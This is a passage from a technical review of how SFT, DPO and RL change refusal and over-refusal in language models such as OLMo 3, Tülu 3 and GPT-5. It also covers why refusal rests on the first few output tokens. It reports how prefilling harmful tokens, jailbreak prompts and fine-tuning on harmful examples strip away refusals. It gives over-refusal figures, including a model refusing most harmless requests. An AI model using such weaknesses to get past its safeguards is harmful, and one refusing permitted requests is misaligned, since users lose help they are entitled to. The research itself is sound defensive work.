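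At least four of the five starting models that the study calls "base" models are released chat models that had already been through post-training. The results therefore show how further training changes existing refusals, not how refusal first appears.

For SFT, the researchers tried several mixtures of helpful responses and refusals. When trained on refusals alone, Llama 3 8B refused every benign prompt after ten steps, or about 320 examples. In the best mixtures for four of the five models, only 5 percent of the examples were refusals.

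The DPO data had 10,000 harmful prompts, each with a refusal preferred to a harmful response, and 10,000 benign prompts. In the version shown here, each benign prompt had a helpful answer preferred to a refusal. Each cell shows the share of benign prompts refused, then the share of harmful prompts refused.

| Model | Released model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% / 86.2% | 16.5% / 92.3% | 16.3% / 88.1% |
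| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 22.0% / 92.8% | 31.3% / 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 22.6% / 92.8% | 17.9% / 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 18.6% / 92.4% | 13.7% / 89.5% |

DPO raised refusal of both harmful and benign prompts in Llama and lowered both in the two Qwen models. After DPO, ALLaM refused fewer harmful prompts but about as many benign ones as before. The researchers did not test the fifth model, Fanar 9B, with this version of DPO, and the value they plot for it is an estimate based on the other models.

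The same preference pairs can therefore move refusal in opposite directions, depending on the model. The researchers repeated this DPO stage with the training files in three different orders, and each of the four models changed in much the same way every time. An earlier version of DPO was less stable, leaving Llama refusing 29.5 percent of benign prompts in one run and 74.8 percent in another.

In that earlier version, the benign pairs ranked two helpful answers instead of a helpful answer and a refusal. When the files alternated between harmful and benign pairs, replacing the rejected answer with a refusal changed the rate of refusals on benign prompts by about one point or less in three models, but in Llama the rate rose from 28.3 to 31.3 percent. Penalizing refusals of benign prompts therefore did little to prevent over-refusal, possibly because the prompts came from a general dataset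 and the models rarely refused them in the first place. Pairs built from harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones might have worked better.

DPO on 10,000 pairs favoring refusal made three models refuse fewer harmful prompts. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on how likely the two responses in a pair are relative to each other. If a refusal becomes half as likely and a harmful response becomes a tenth as likely, the loss still falls. Other responses then become more likely, and they need not be harmful. When the researchers checked 44 responses that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt, they classified 25 as harmful. The rest were partial refusals, confused responses or safe redirections.

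Some of the smaller changes may be errors by the judge, which agreed with human labels on 88.7 percent of 300 responses. The experiment tested only one recipe, so other preference data might have preserved the refusals learned in SFT. The released checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 provide a test with different data. DPO without any safety pairs can erode refusal further.

### Rewards for refusing and for answering

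Developers can also write a reward for the refusal decision itself. OpenAI did this for its reasoning models o1 and o3 with a method called deliberative alignment. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes that method as the starting point for its own.

Deliberative alignment begins with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt, the written safety policy for that type of request, and an instruction to consult the policy before deciding whether to comply. Another model removes unsafe answers. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompt and trains on the remaining reasoning and answers, so the model learns to recall and apply the policy without seeing it. In the reinforcement learning stage, OpenAI rewards the model for refusing harmful requests but not for refusing benign ones.

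This reward can make a model sensitive to wording. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 two questions about igniting fireworks material from a distance. Both requested the same technical details, but one sounded more suspicious. The model fully answered the neutral version and refused the other. Because the details were the same, the model was wrong either to answer the first or to refuse the second.

For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a method it calls safe completions, which rewards the content of the answer. A reward model scores the response for safety $s$ and helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the final reward is their product:

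$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response can count as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal well and offers useful alternatives. The scores in the table are invented to show the effect.

| Request | Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Harmful | Refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
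| Benign | Full answer | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Benign | Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

If the reward counted only correct refusals, a bare refusal of the harmful request could earn the full reward. Multiplying the scores makes a bare refusal a poor choice for either request, so the formula discourages both harmful help and over-refusal. It also avoids the incentive that made Anthropic's early models evasive.

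OpenAI also changed the SFT examples to teach the model to choose between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal with an explanation and alternatives. Under the old policy on illegal activity, the model refused anything that resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the model considers whether its response would make harm materially easier, so it can give a general overview of how car thieves work, for example. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should still refuse, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

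To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained one model to refuse in the old way and another to give safe completions, using the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer when a request could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose, and about as safe when the purpose was clearly benign or clearly malicious. It was also more helpful, and its remaining safety failures were less severe.

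This is a well-controlled comparison of two complete training methods, but it does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the SFT examples also changed. Studies of open models cannot yet isolate that effect either. Tülu 3's RL stage, for instance, rewards only correct math and instruction following, so studies of its checkpoints may understate how much RL shapes refusal in commercial models. Google DeepMind's finding that most of Gemini's safety properties come from pretraining and SFT suggests that RL's contribution also varies between developers.

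Since OpenAI published its method in August 2025, other researchers have moved in a similar direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of post-training work that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. This makes refusals harder to count. GPT-5's response to the fireworks question opened with an apology, withheld the technical details, and suggested professional standards and a checklist for suppliers. Phrase matching would label both this response and o3's one-sentence reply to the more suspicious question as refusals, although GPT-5's response is much more useful to someone planning a legal fireworks display.

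## Refusal at each released stage of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3

The checkpoints that Ai2 released after each post-training stage of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 show when a model starts to refuse and whether later training makes it refuse more or less.

### How the models are related

| Model | Starting point | Post-training stages |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 base | SFT, DPO, RL |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | OLMo 2 base | SFT, DPO, RL |
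| OLMo 3 Think | OLMo 3 base | SFT, DPO, RL |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | OLMo 3 Think after SFT | A second SFT stage, DPO, RL |
| OLMo 3 RL-Zero | OLMo 3 base | RL only |

Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 each use a single sequence of training stages to turn a base model into a chat model, but OLMo 3 has three branches: Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer; Instruct models, which answer directly; and RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO so that Ai2 could study how pretraining data affects RL.

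The Instruct branch starts from the Think branch's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. *Olmo 3* describes a development test in which this raised Instruct's average on ten ability tests from 44.5 to 47.8. The Instruct SFT checkpoint has therefore gone through SFT twice, with safety examples both times, so its refusals could come from either round.

Even the OLMo 3 base model was trained on chat data. After the main pretraining run, Ai2 trained it on 100 billion tokens of selected text, a step called midtraining. This text included examples from the Tülu 3 SFT data, with blank lines between messages instead of chat markers. Because the SFT data include safety examples, the midtraining text probably contained many refusals by a chat assistant. Outsiders can check this by searching the OLMo 3 data, while they can only suspect the same of Qwen's base models.

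### Safety data at each stage

Ai2 used the same three safety datasets for Tülu 3 and for both main branches of OLMo 3. The prompt counts in the table include some harmless prompts with helpful responses.

| Stage | CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | WildJailbreak | Share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT | 10,983 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 12% |
| OLMo 3 Think SFT (7B) | 10,227 | 38,315 | 41,100 | 4% |
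| OLMo 3 Think DPO | 927 | 5,338 | 5,616 | 6% |
| OLMo 3 Instruct SFT | 10,957 | 49,373 | 49,965 | 5% |
| OLMo 3 Instruct DPO | 2,203 | 12,037 | 12,431 | 10% |
| All RL stages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The Think DPO counts describe the full set of 200,000 pairs. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 150,000.

No RL stage lists a safety dataset, but a few safety prompts may have entered OLMo 3's RL data through its general chat category. Ai2 took 7,129 of Think's 104,869 RL prompts and 18,955 of Instruct's 171,950 from the Tülu 3 SFT data. Another language model scores each response to these prompts by comparing it with a reference answer, so refusing earns a high reward when the reference answer is a refusal. Ai2 dropped prompts on which trial responses matched the reference very poorly or very well, so it is unclear how many safety prompts remained.

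Instruct SFT also contains refusals unrelated to harm. Its 227,579 tool-use prompts include simulated conversations in which the assistant declines because none of its tools can do what the user wants.

### Unsafe rates in the Instruct and Think branches

In an outside comparison, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) at Cognizant AI Lab tested twelve 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 checkpoints. Their paper, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harm, and 1,200 from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry group MLCommons.

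Each model answered every request once, with greedy decoding. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer gave substantive help with the harmful request. A second judge, supplied with SORRY-Bench, decided whether the response fulfilled the request.

| Checkpoint | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate | Fulfilled, SORRY-Bench's own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
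| Think SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think RL | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |
| Instruct SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct RL | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |

The unsafe rate fell by far the most during SFT. The Think SFT stage cut the base model's rate on SORRY-Bench from 39.0 to 8.9 percent, and the second round of SFT in the Instruct branch cut it to 3.0 percent. DPO then raised the rate in both branches and on both tests, even though 6 to 10 percent of its prompts came from safety datasets.

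RL lowered the unsafe rate again on SORRY-Bench, but Instruct's unsafe rate on AILuminate rose slightly, to about twice that of the Instruct SFT checkpoint. By the second judge's ratings, the finished Instruct model also fulfilled far more harmful requests than the SFT checkpoint.

On SORRY-Bench, Instruct SFT and Instruct RL differ by only about four requests under the main judge. When Latif and colleagues reran the SFT checkpoint with the same settings, it scored 3.9 percent, the same as Instruct RL. On AILuminate, the rerun scored 5.4 percent, compared with 4.8 percent in the first run, so the rise to 9.8 percent is much larger than the variation between runs.

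Think models were less safe than Instruct models at every stage. Part of the gap may come from reasoning. Latif and colleagues also tested four sizes of Qwen3, a model family that lets users switch reasoning on and off. Switching it on raised the unsafe rate by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points with the same weights, although the smallest increase could be due to chance. The two OLMo branches also differ in training data, so this comparison cannot show how much of their gap comes from reasoning.

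### RL directly from the base model

Ai2 trained five RL-Zero models from the same base model, each with a different kind of reward. If RL alone could teach a model to avoid giving harmful help, that behavior should appear in these models.

| Reward | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate | Fulfilled, SORRY-Bench's own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| General chat | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |
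| Math | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| Code | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| Mix of all four | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |
| Instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |

The general chat model gave harmful help more often than the base model. Its reward came from a language model that scored the quality of each response. *Olmo 3* lists helpfulness, relevance and accuracy among the criteria for responses with a reference answer. Rewarding good answers without penalizing harmful ones could well make a model more willing to help with any request.

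But the base model may have been bad at answering rather than reluctant to answer. About 61 percent of its SORRY-Bench responses were not unsafe, which can include refusals, nonsense and off-topic text. The small OLMo 2 base model that Labunets studied refused few harmful prompts, which suggests that real refusals may be a minority here too. In that case, a model that learned to stay on topic would give more harmful answers even if it refused just as often. Latif and colleagues also prompted the base model with plain text and the other checkpoints with chat templates, so the prompt format may explain some of the difference.

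The same problem makes the instruction-following model's low rate hard to interpret. Its reward was 1 if the response met every formal constraint in the prompt, such as a required number of paragraphs, and 0 otherwise, so a response could get full reward without saying anything useful. In a related experiment on a Think checkpoint, Ai2 found that RL on instruction following alone led to lower scores on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, than RL on mixed data. The RL-Zero model may therefore give harmless answers to harmful requests because it gives poor answers to most requests.

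Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, can lower these scores to zero by degrading the output. SORRY-Bench's judge found that the Instruct SFT checkpoint fulfilled 14.7 percent of the harmful requests at temperature 0 and none at 1.6, because its output had broken down.

Testing the instruction-following model on ordinary harmless requests would help explain its low unsafe rate. If it answered them well, the low rate would probably reflect real refusals or safe redirections. The study did not include this test or one for over-refusal.

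### Refusal and over-refusal in Ai2's own tests

Ai2's own safety tests come closer to measuring refusal. Ai2 used six during development, and in four of them WildGuard labels each response as a refusal or not. One of these four, WildJailbreak, has 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless requests, all written in the elaborate style of a jailbreak. Each group has its own score, so readers can distinguish refusal of harmful requests from over-refusal.

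The table also shows overall accuracy on XSTest and the unsafe rate on HarmBench, as judged by WildGuard. All figures are averages of three runs.

| Model | Stage | Harmful WildJailbreak requests refused | Harmless WildJailbreak requests refused | XSTest accuracy | Unsafe, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | SFT | 80.9% | 11.9% | 91.3% | 12.3% |
| | DPO | 72.5% | 3.6% | 93.1% | 5.7% |
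| | RL | 69.1% | 2.0% | 93.2% | 5.1% |
| Instruct 32B | SFT | 83.5% | 13.1% | 93.0% | 9.5% |
| | DPO | 51.5% | 0.4% | 95.1% | 6.1% |
| | RL | 60.5% | 1.2% | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| Think 7B | SFT | 23.4% | 0.9% | 91.6% | 32.2% |
| | DPO | 27.5% | 1.5% | 91.6% | 27.3% |
| | RL | 39.0% | 1.2% | 90.9% | 24.6% |
| Think 32B | SFT | 17.6% | 0.8% | 93.0% | 33.5% |
| | DPO | 17.5% | 0.4% | 92.1% | 30.3% |
| | RL | 25.6% | 0.3% | 93.9% | 26.5% |

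In the Instruct branch, DPO reduced the models' refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. In the 32-billion-parameter model, over-refusal almost disappeared, but refusal of harmful requests also fell by 32 percentage points.

XSTest accuracy barely reflects these changes, staying between 90.9 and 95.1 percent throughout. The test has only 450 prompts, so the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's gain after DPO comes to about eight more correct decisions. Accuracy can also stay the same when a model refuses fewer safe prompts and fewer unsafe ones. At least some of Instruct's gain probably came from the safe prompts, since over-refusal on WildJailbreak also fell.

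### Why the two SFT stages differ

After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter Think model refused 23.4 percent of the harmful WildJailbreak requests, compared with 80.9 percent for Instruct. The amount of safety data in each stage does not explain the difference, since both used roughly 40,000 to 50,000 WildJailbreak prompts.

The responses differed, however. For Think SFT, Ai2 had DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, write new reasoning and answers for the safety prompts. If R1 answered many of the harmful requests, Think learned to answer them too, just as models learn refusals from other teachers. Instruct SFT builds on the OLMo 2 data, in which Ai2 replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with ones from GPT-4.1, so its safety responses probably came from models that refused more often.

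Instruct also had the advantage of two rounds of SFT, and it answers without reasoning first. A fairer test would be to train two versions of Think on its existing prompts, one with R1's responses and the other with responses from a teacher that reliably refuses harmful requests.

### Why DPO reduced refusals in Instruct

The drop in Instruct's refusals likely comes from its DPO data. Ai2 built many of the pairs with a chosen response from Qwen3 32B and a rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, on the principle that the larger model usually gives better answers. Neither response has to be a refusal, so if both models comply with a harmful request, DPO trains OLMo toward the larger model's answer.

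With its reasoning switched off, as it was for the Instruct data, Qwen3 32B refused 25.7 percent of the harmful requests in the WildJailbreak test and 0.7 percent of the harmless ones. It probably refused the WildJailbreak training prompts at similar rates. If so, most of its chosen responses to harmful jailbreak prompts were not refusals. After DPO, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests both moved toward Qwen's.

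Training on prompts from a safety dataset therefore does not necessarily teach a model to refuse. The 26,671 safety prompts in Instruct's DPO data may have taught the model to refuse less. The dataset is public, so anyone with a refusal classifier could test this by comparing the number of pairs in which only the chosen response is a refusal with the number in which only the rejected response is.

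DPO lowered the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's rate of unsafe responses on HarmBench from 9.5 to 6.1 percent, even though Qwen3 32B's rate without reasoning was 22.7 percent. Imitation of Qwen therefore does not fully explain DPO's effect. Instruct's DPO data also include pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, and some of those may have favored safer responses.

DPO had less effect on Think's refusals, possibly because Ai2 used a lower learning rate. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate was $8 \times 10^{-8}$ in the Think branch and $1 \times 10^{-6}$, about 12 times as high, in the Instruct branch.

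### Disagreement between the tests

DPO made every model in the table safer in Ai2's HarmBench results, but the outside audit found that it made both 7-billion-parameter models less safe on SORRY-Bench and AILuminate.

The results may differ partly because the benchmarks contain different kinds of requests. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text and misinformation, for example, while SORRY-Bench spreads its requests evenly over 44 categories. The evaluations also used different judges, and Ai2 sampled responses with some randomness, whereas Latif and colleagues used greedy decoding.

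Another possibility is that the model refused no less often after DPO, but gave substantive help where its responses to harmful requests had been vague. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's AlpacaEval score rose from 21.8 to 43.3 after DPO, and a model that gives better answers in general may also give better answers to harmful requests. Publishing refusal labels alongside the unsafe labels for SORRY-Bench and AILuminate would show whether this happened.

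Some of Ai2's other tests may be too close to the training data. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix supply both training prompts and test prompts. Even if no prompt appears in both sets, the model was trained on requests in the same style, so results on these tests may overstate how well its refusals carry over to unfamiliar requests.

### A longer RL run that increased refusals

The largest increase in refusals after SFT came from an RL run without a dedicated safety dataset. Ai2 released the 32-billion-parameter Think model after 750 RL steps, then continued the run on the same data to 2,300 steps and released the result as OLMo 3.1 Think.

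| Test | After 750 steps | After 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildJailbreak requests refused | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests refused | 0.3% | 7.7% |
| Requests in a well-known jailbreak template refused | 20.2% | 54.7% |
| HarmBench requests that obtained unsafe output | 26.5% | 10.3% |
| XSTest accuracy | 93.9% | 91.8% |

The extra training made the model refuse more requests, including some harmless ones. This comparison isolates the effect of that training better than most comparisons between stages do, because the starting model, data and training objective stayed the same. WildGuard labeled the responses as refusals, so broken output cannot explain the increase.

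It is less clear which part of the RL data was responsible. One candidate is the chat prompts from Tülu 3. If some of their reference answers were refusals, the model earned a reward for declining those requests, and 1,550 more steps gave it many more chances to learn from them. The WildChat prompts could have had a similar effect if the judge gave high scores to refusals of offensive requests.

Instruction-following prompts are another possible source, but the chat data seem more likely because it isn't obvious why practice with formal constraints would teach a model to decline harmful requests. The evidence for instruction-following prompts is that they tied with math as the largest category in the RL data, and the model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1 during the extra steps. The instruction-following RL-Zero model also had the lowest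 unsafe rate in its group.

Ai2 says its RL experiments took too much time and compute for it to test every dataset separately. Repeating the last 1,550 steps without the chat prompts would show whether those prompts affect refusal, but it would take a lot of compute. Searching the prompts' reference answers for refusals would take less and could be done first.

RL did not increase refusals in every OLMo 3 model. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model refused fewer harmful WildJailbreak requests after RL, and its refusal rate on the well-known jailbreak template fell from 82.9 to 75.2 percent. The RL run lasted only 450 steps and started from a model that already refused most such requests.

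Google DeepMind attributed most of Gemini's safety-related properties to pretraining and SFT, but in OLMo 3.1 Think, most refusals of harmful WildJailbreak requests appeared during RL. This model's refusal rate was unusually low after SFT, so RL may have had more room to raise it than in a model whose SFT data taught refusal well.

### Average safety scores for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2

The scores available for each stage of Tülu 3 are averages over the same six tests. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 93.1 after SFT, but Lambert and colleagues report only 85.5 for the finished model. The 405-billion-parameter model's average fell from 87.7 after SFT to 85.5 after DPO, then rose to 86.7 after RL. As in OLMo 3 Instruct, refusal-related scores were at or near their highest after SFT, and later training lowered them somewhat.

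These scores alone do not show whether Tülu 3 refused fewer harmful requests or more harmless ones. An average can also stay nearly the same while refusal behavior changes. For example, the score of OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model rose only from 89.5 to 89.9 after DPO, but its refusal of harmful WildJailbreak requests fell by 8 percentage points and its over-refusal fell by about the same amount.

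A model that refuses almost everything can still get a high average. K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, averaged 88.5, higher than any OLMo 3 Think model, yet it refused 94.3 percent of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Those requests make up only half of one of the six tests, so they had little effect on the average.

For the finished OLMo 2 models, *Olmo 3* reports average scores of 91.1 at 7 billion parameters and 84.2 at 32 billion. The smaller model refused 76.8 percent of the harmful WildJailbreak requests and 3.2 percent of the harmless ones. The larger model refused less often in both cases, at 50.3 and 0.9 percent. This does not show that size reduces refusal, because the two models also differ in training.

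### Other changes between checkpoints

Each stage changes both the data and the training objective. Instruct SFT, for instance, trains the model to imitate one set of responses, and DPO then trains it on comparisons between responses from other models. If refusals fall after DPO, the cause could be the DPO loss or the responses Ai2 chose. Experiments by Zbib and colleagues suggest that both matter, since DPO reduced some models' refusals of harmful requests even when every pair for a harmful prompt favored refusing.

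The order of stages may matter too. Ai2 found that RL generally improved abilities more after DPO than directly after SFT. The same could be true of refusal, but the released checkpoints include only one order for each branch.

For DPO, Ai2 tried different learning rates and amounts of data, then chose among the resulting models using test scores and informal conversations. The released Think SFT model is a weighted average of two models trained with different learning rates. A change in refusal from one stage to the next therefore partly reflects these choices, and another acceptable candidate might have refused more or less.

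In one DPO experiment, Ai2 removed the safety prompts from a development mix, and the model's average on nine tests of skills such as math, coding and instruction following fell from 54.3 to 51.0. The published comparison doesn't include safety tests. Running the WildJailbreak test on models trained with and without the safety prompts would show whether the prompts helped preserve refusal, had no effect, or taught the model to comply.

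## Why refusal rests on the first few output tokens

Comparing checkpoints shows when in training a model starts to refuse, but not which part of its responses the training changed. In several chat models, most of the change is in the first few tokens, a pattern known as shallow refusal. The main evidence comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025), first released in June 2024.

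### How an opening commits the rest of a response

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model asked for help with a burglary opens with an apology 10 percent of the time. It goes on to refuse in 95 percent of cases after an apology and in 5 percent after any other opening. Its overall refusal rate is then 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14 percent.

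Now suppose training changes only the first step, so that the model opens with an apology 98 percent of the time. The refusal rate rises to 93 percent, although the model continues each opening exactly as before. If a response opens some other way, the trained model is as likely as the base model to help with the burglary.

The same shortcut works for suppressing harmful answers. If training lowers the probability of an answer's first token to zero, the probability of the whole answer is zero, even if the model would certainly complete it once given that token.

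### Three measurements

Qi and colleagues tested whether base models can continue a refusal once it has been started for them. They took 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark, wrote the first words of each response themselves, and had the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B write the rest. GPT-4 rated the responses for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

| Opening supplied | Harmful responses, Llama 2 7B base | Harmful responses, Gemma 7B base |
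|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest opening, the base models were almost as safe as their chat versions, which gave harmful responses to 0 and 2.1 percent of the instructions without a supplied opening. The table shows only the rates of harmful responses, so the remaining responses were not necessarily all refusals. The chat models nearly always use such openings. Llama 2's chat version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of cases, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" in 96.7 percent.

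The second measurement compared the base and chat models token by token using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model assign to each possible next token $v$. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. It is about 1.15 if there are only two possible tokens and the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8.

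The researchers took harmful answers to the 330 instructions, written by a version of GPT-3.5 without its safeguards, and computed the divergence at each position. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models predicted its next token much as the base models did. Llama 2's chat version produced harmful output in 42.1 percent of cases when its response already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0 percent when it contained the first 40.

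Later fine-tuning also changes the model's predictions most at the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples and found that the loss and its gradients were largest at those positions. In six training steps, the harmful response rate rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent, and the model's predictions moved furthest from the original at those positions.

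To test whether the early changes caused the loss of refusal, the team repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that mainly kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's. The harmful response rate was 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. A uniformly weak penalty resulted in a rate of 86.2 percent, so the improvement came from protecting the early tokens. Part of the benefit depended on raising the learning rate gradually. With the early-token penalty but without this step, the rate was 29.1 percent.

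### What the base model contributes

In the first test, the base model completed a refusal after the researchers supplied its opening. Post-training seems to teach the model to produce that opening itself. The model mainly needs to learn when to start a refusal, and it does not need thousands of examples to learn how one continues, because it learned that from pretraining text.

A base model's ability to finish a refusal when given the opening words is weak evidence that refusal begins in the base model and post-training strengthens it. A base model can continue almost any kind of text, including a harmful answer, so finishing a refusal does not show that it connects harmful requests with refusing. Some base models refuse without a supplied opening, which is better evidence of that connection.

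Post-training also changed more than how responses begin. The chat models gave no harmful responses after any of the supplied phrases, while the base models gave some after every phrase. Qi and colleagues compared only base and finished models, so their results cannot show whether SFT or preference training made the early tokens so important. Repeating the comparison on each Tülu 3 or OLMo 3 checkpoint would show which stage was responsible.

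### Why training concentrates on early tokens

One reason is that people who write example responses do not normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse, so SFT data contains few examples of recovering from a harmful start. In RL, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces such a start, so there is little to penalize.

A second reason is that the later words of a refusal are easy to predict. In SFT, the gradient on the correct token's logit has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If a base model gives the first word of an apology a probability of 0.05 and a later word 0.98, the gradient sizes are 0.95 and 0.02.

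Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, gave a proof of this idea for both SFT and DPO. They assumed that the base model is almost certain of each next token after some position, and showed that the training signal from later positions is then small. To check the assumption, they measured next-token probabilities in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response. For both kinds of response, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then leveled off.

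But the models' predictions were far from certain. Lyu and colleagues argue that a probability of around 0.5 is already high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible. But at 0.5 the push is still half its maximum size, and a long refusal has many more late tokens than early ones. The proof also applies only at the start of training. Predictability probably explains only part of the concentration.

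Young (2026) concludes in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that standard training objectives give no signal to later positions once earlier tokens have settled whether a response is harmful, so better optimization cannot make refusal deeper. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes this to token position. Early tokens affect every later prediction, so the weights that produce them receive gradients from many parts of the loss, while late tokens contribute little gradient beyond that from their own predictions.

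These explanations predict different results for a model that decides late. Training should still change the opening most if position matters most, but should change the tokens near the decision most if the decision matters more. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to write an assessment and then a token stating its decision before it replies. Its predictions differed from those of an unaligned model using the same format throughout the assessment. The difference peaked near the decision token and then gradually disappeared. This favors the decision explanation, although the result comes from only one training method.

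Later positions can also change more than Young's result might suggest. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. At positions 20 to 100, the average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a method that divides training into stages. Standard DPO therefore had some effect well beyond the opening, although suppressing a harmful token does not guarantee that the model refuses instead.

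### Training a model to recover

If models refuse only at the start because their training data never show a late refusal, developers can add some. Qi and colleagues made 256 examples from a harmful request $x$, a harmful response $h$ and a refusal $r$. In half of the training samples the model learned the ordinary refusal. In the others, it saw the first $k$ tokens of the harmful response, with $k$ chosen at random from 1 to 100, and learned to switch to the refusal:

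$$L_{\text{recovery}} = -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\leq k})$$

The resulting text is often incoherent because the response breaks off mid-sentence to refuse. To preserve the model's other behavior, the team mixed in ordinary Alpaca requests paired with the model's own earlier answers. The table shows how often Llama 2's chat version gave harmful responses in several tests.

| Test | Before recovery training | After recovery training |
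|---|---|---|
| Response already contains 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Response already contains 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized jailbreak prompts, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Code-based jailbreaks | 82.5% | 53.5% |

Recovery training worked best on the problem it was designed for. It helped less with jailbreaks that disguise the request, perhaps because recovery depends on identifying the request as harmful. It also gave limited protection against fine-tuning on harmful examples, after which the model still gave harmful responses 55.2 percent of the time.

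The model learned to recover mainly from harmful starts about as long as those in its training data. When the training starts were at most 5 tokens long, the harmful response rate was 3.0 percent after a 5-token start but 41.8 percent after a 40-token start. When they were up to 100 tokens long, the rate was 6.7 percent even after a 160-token start.

The training lowered the model's measured performance only slightly. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent, and its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, math and coding changed little. None of these tests measures over-refusal, and a model trained to break off and refuse could well do so in harmless answers too. Meta had not released Llama 2's alignment data, so the researchers started from a finished chat model and could not test recovery examples as part of the original training.

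A model that has started a harmful response may already have the information it needs to recover. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of recognizing harm become clearer as a harmful response gets longer. Partway through the response, the researchers inserted the template tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn. The signs were easy to read only at these tokens and were much fainter in the response's ordinary words. Shallow refusal may therefore be partly a failure to use this information after the response has begun.

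Lyu and colleagues argue that making refusal deeper is not enough, because a response can turn harmful even after a long, proper refusal. They propose training models to refuse from any point in a response, not only after a harmful start.

### Starting a refusal and finishing it

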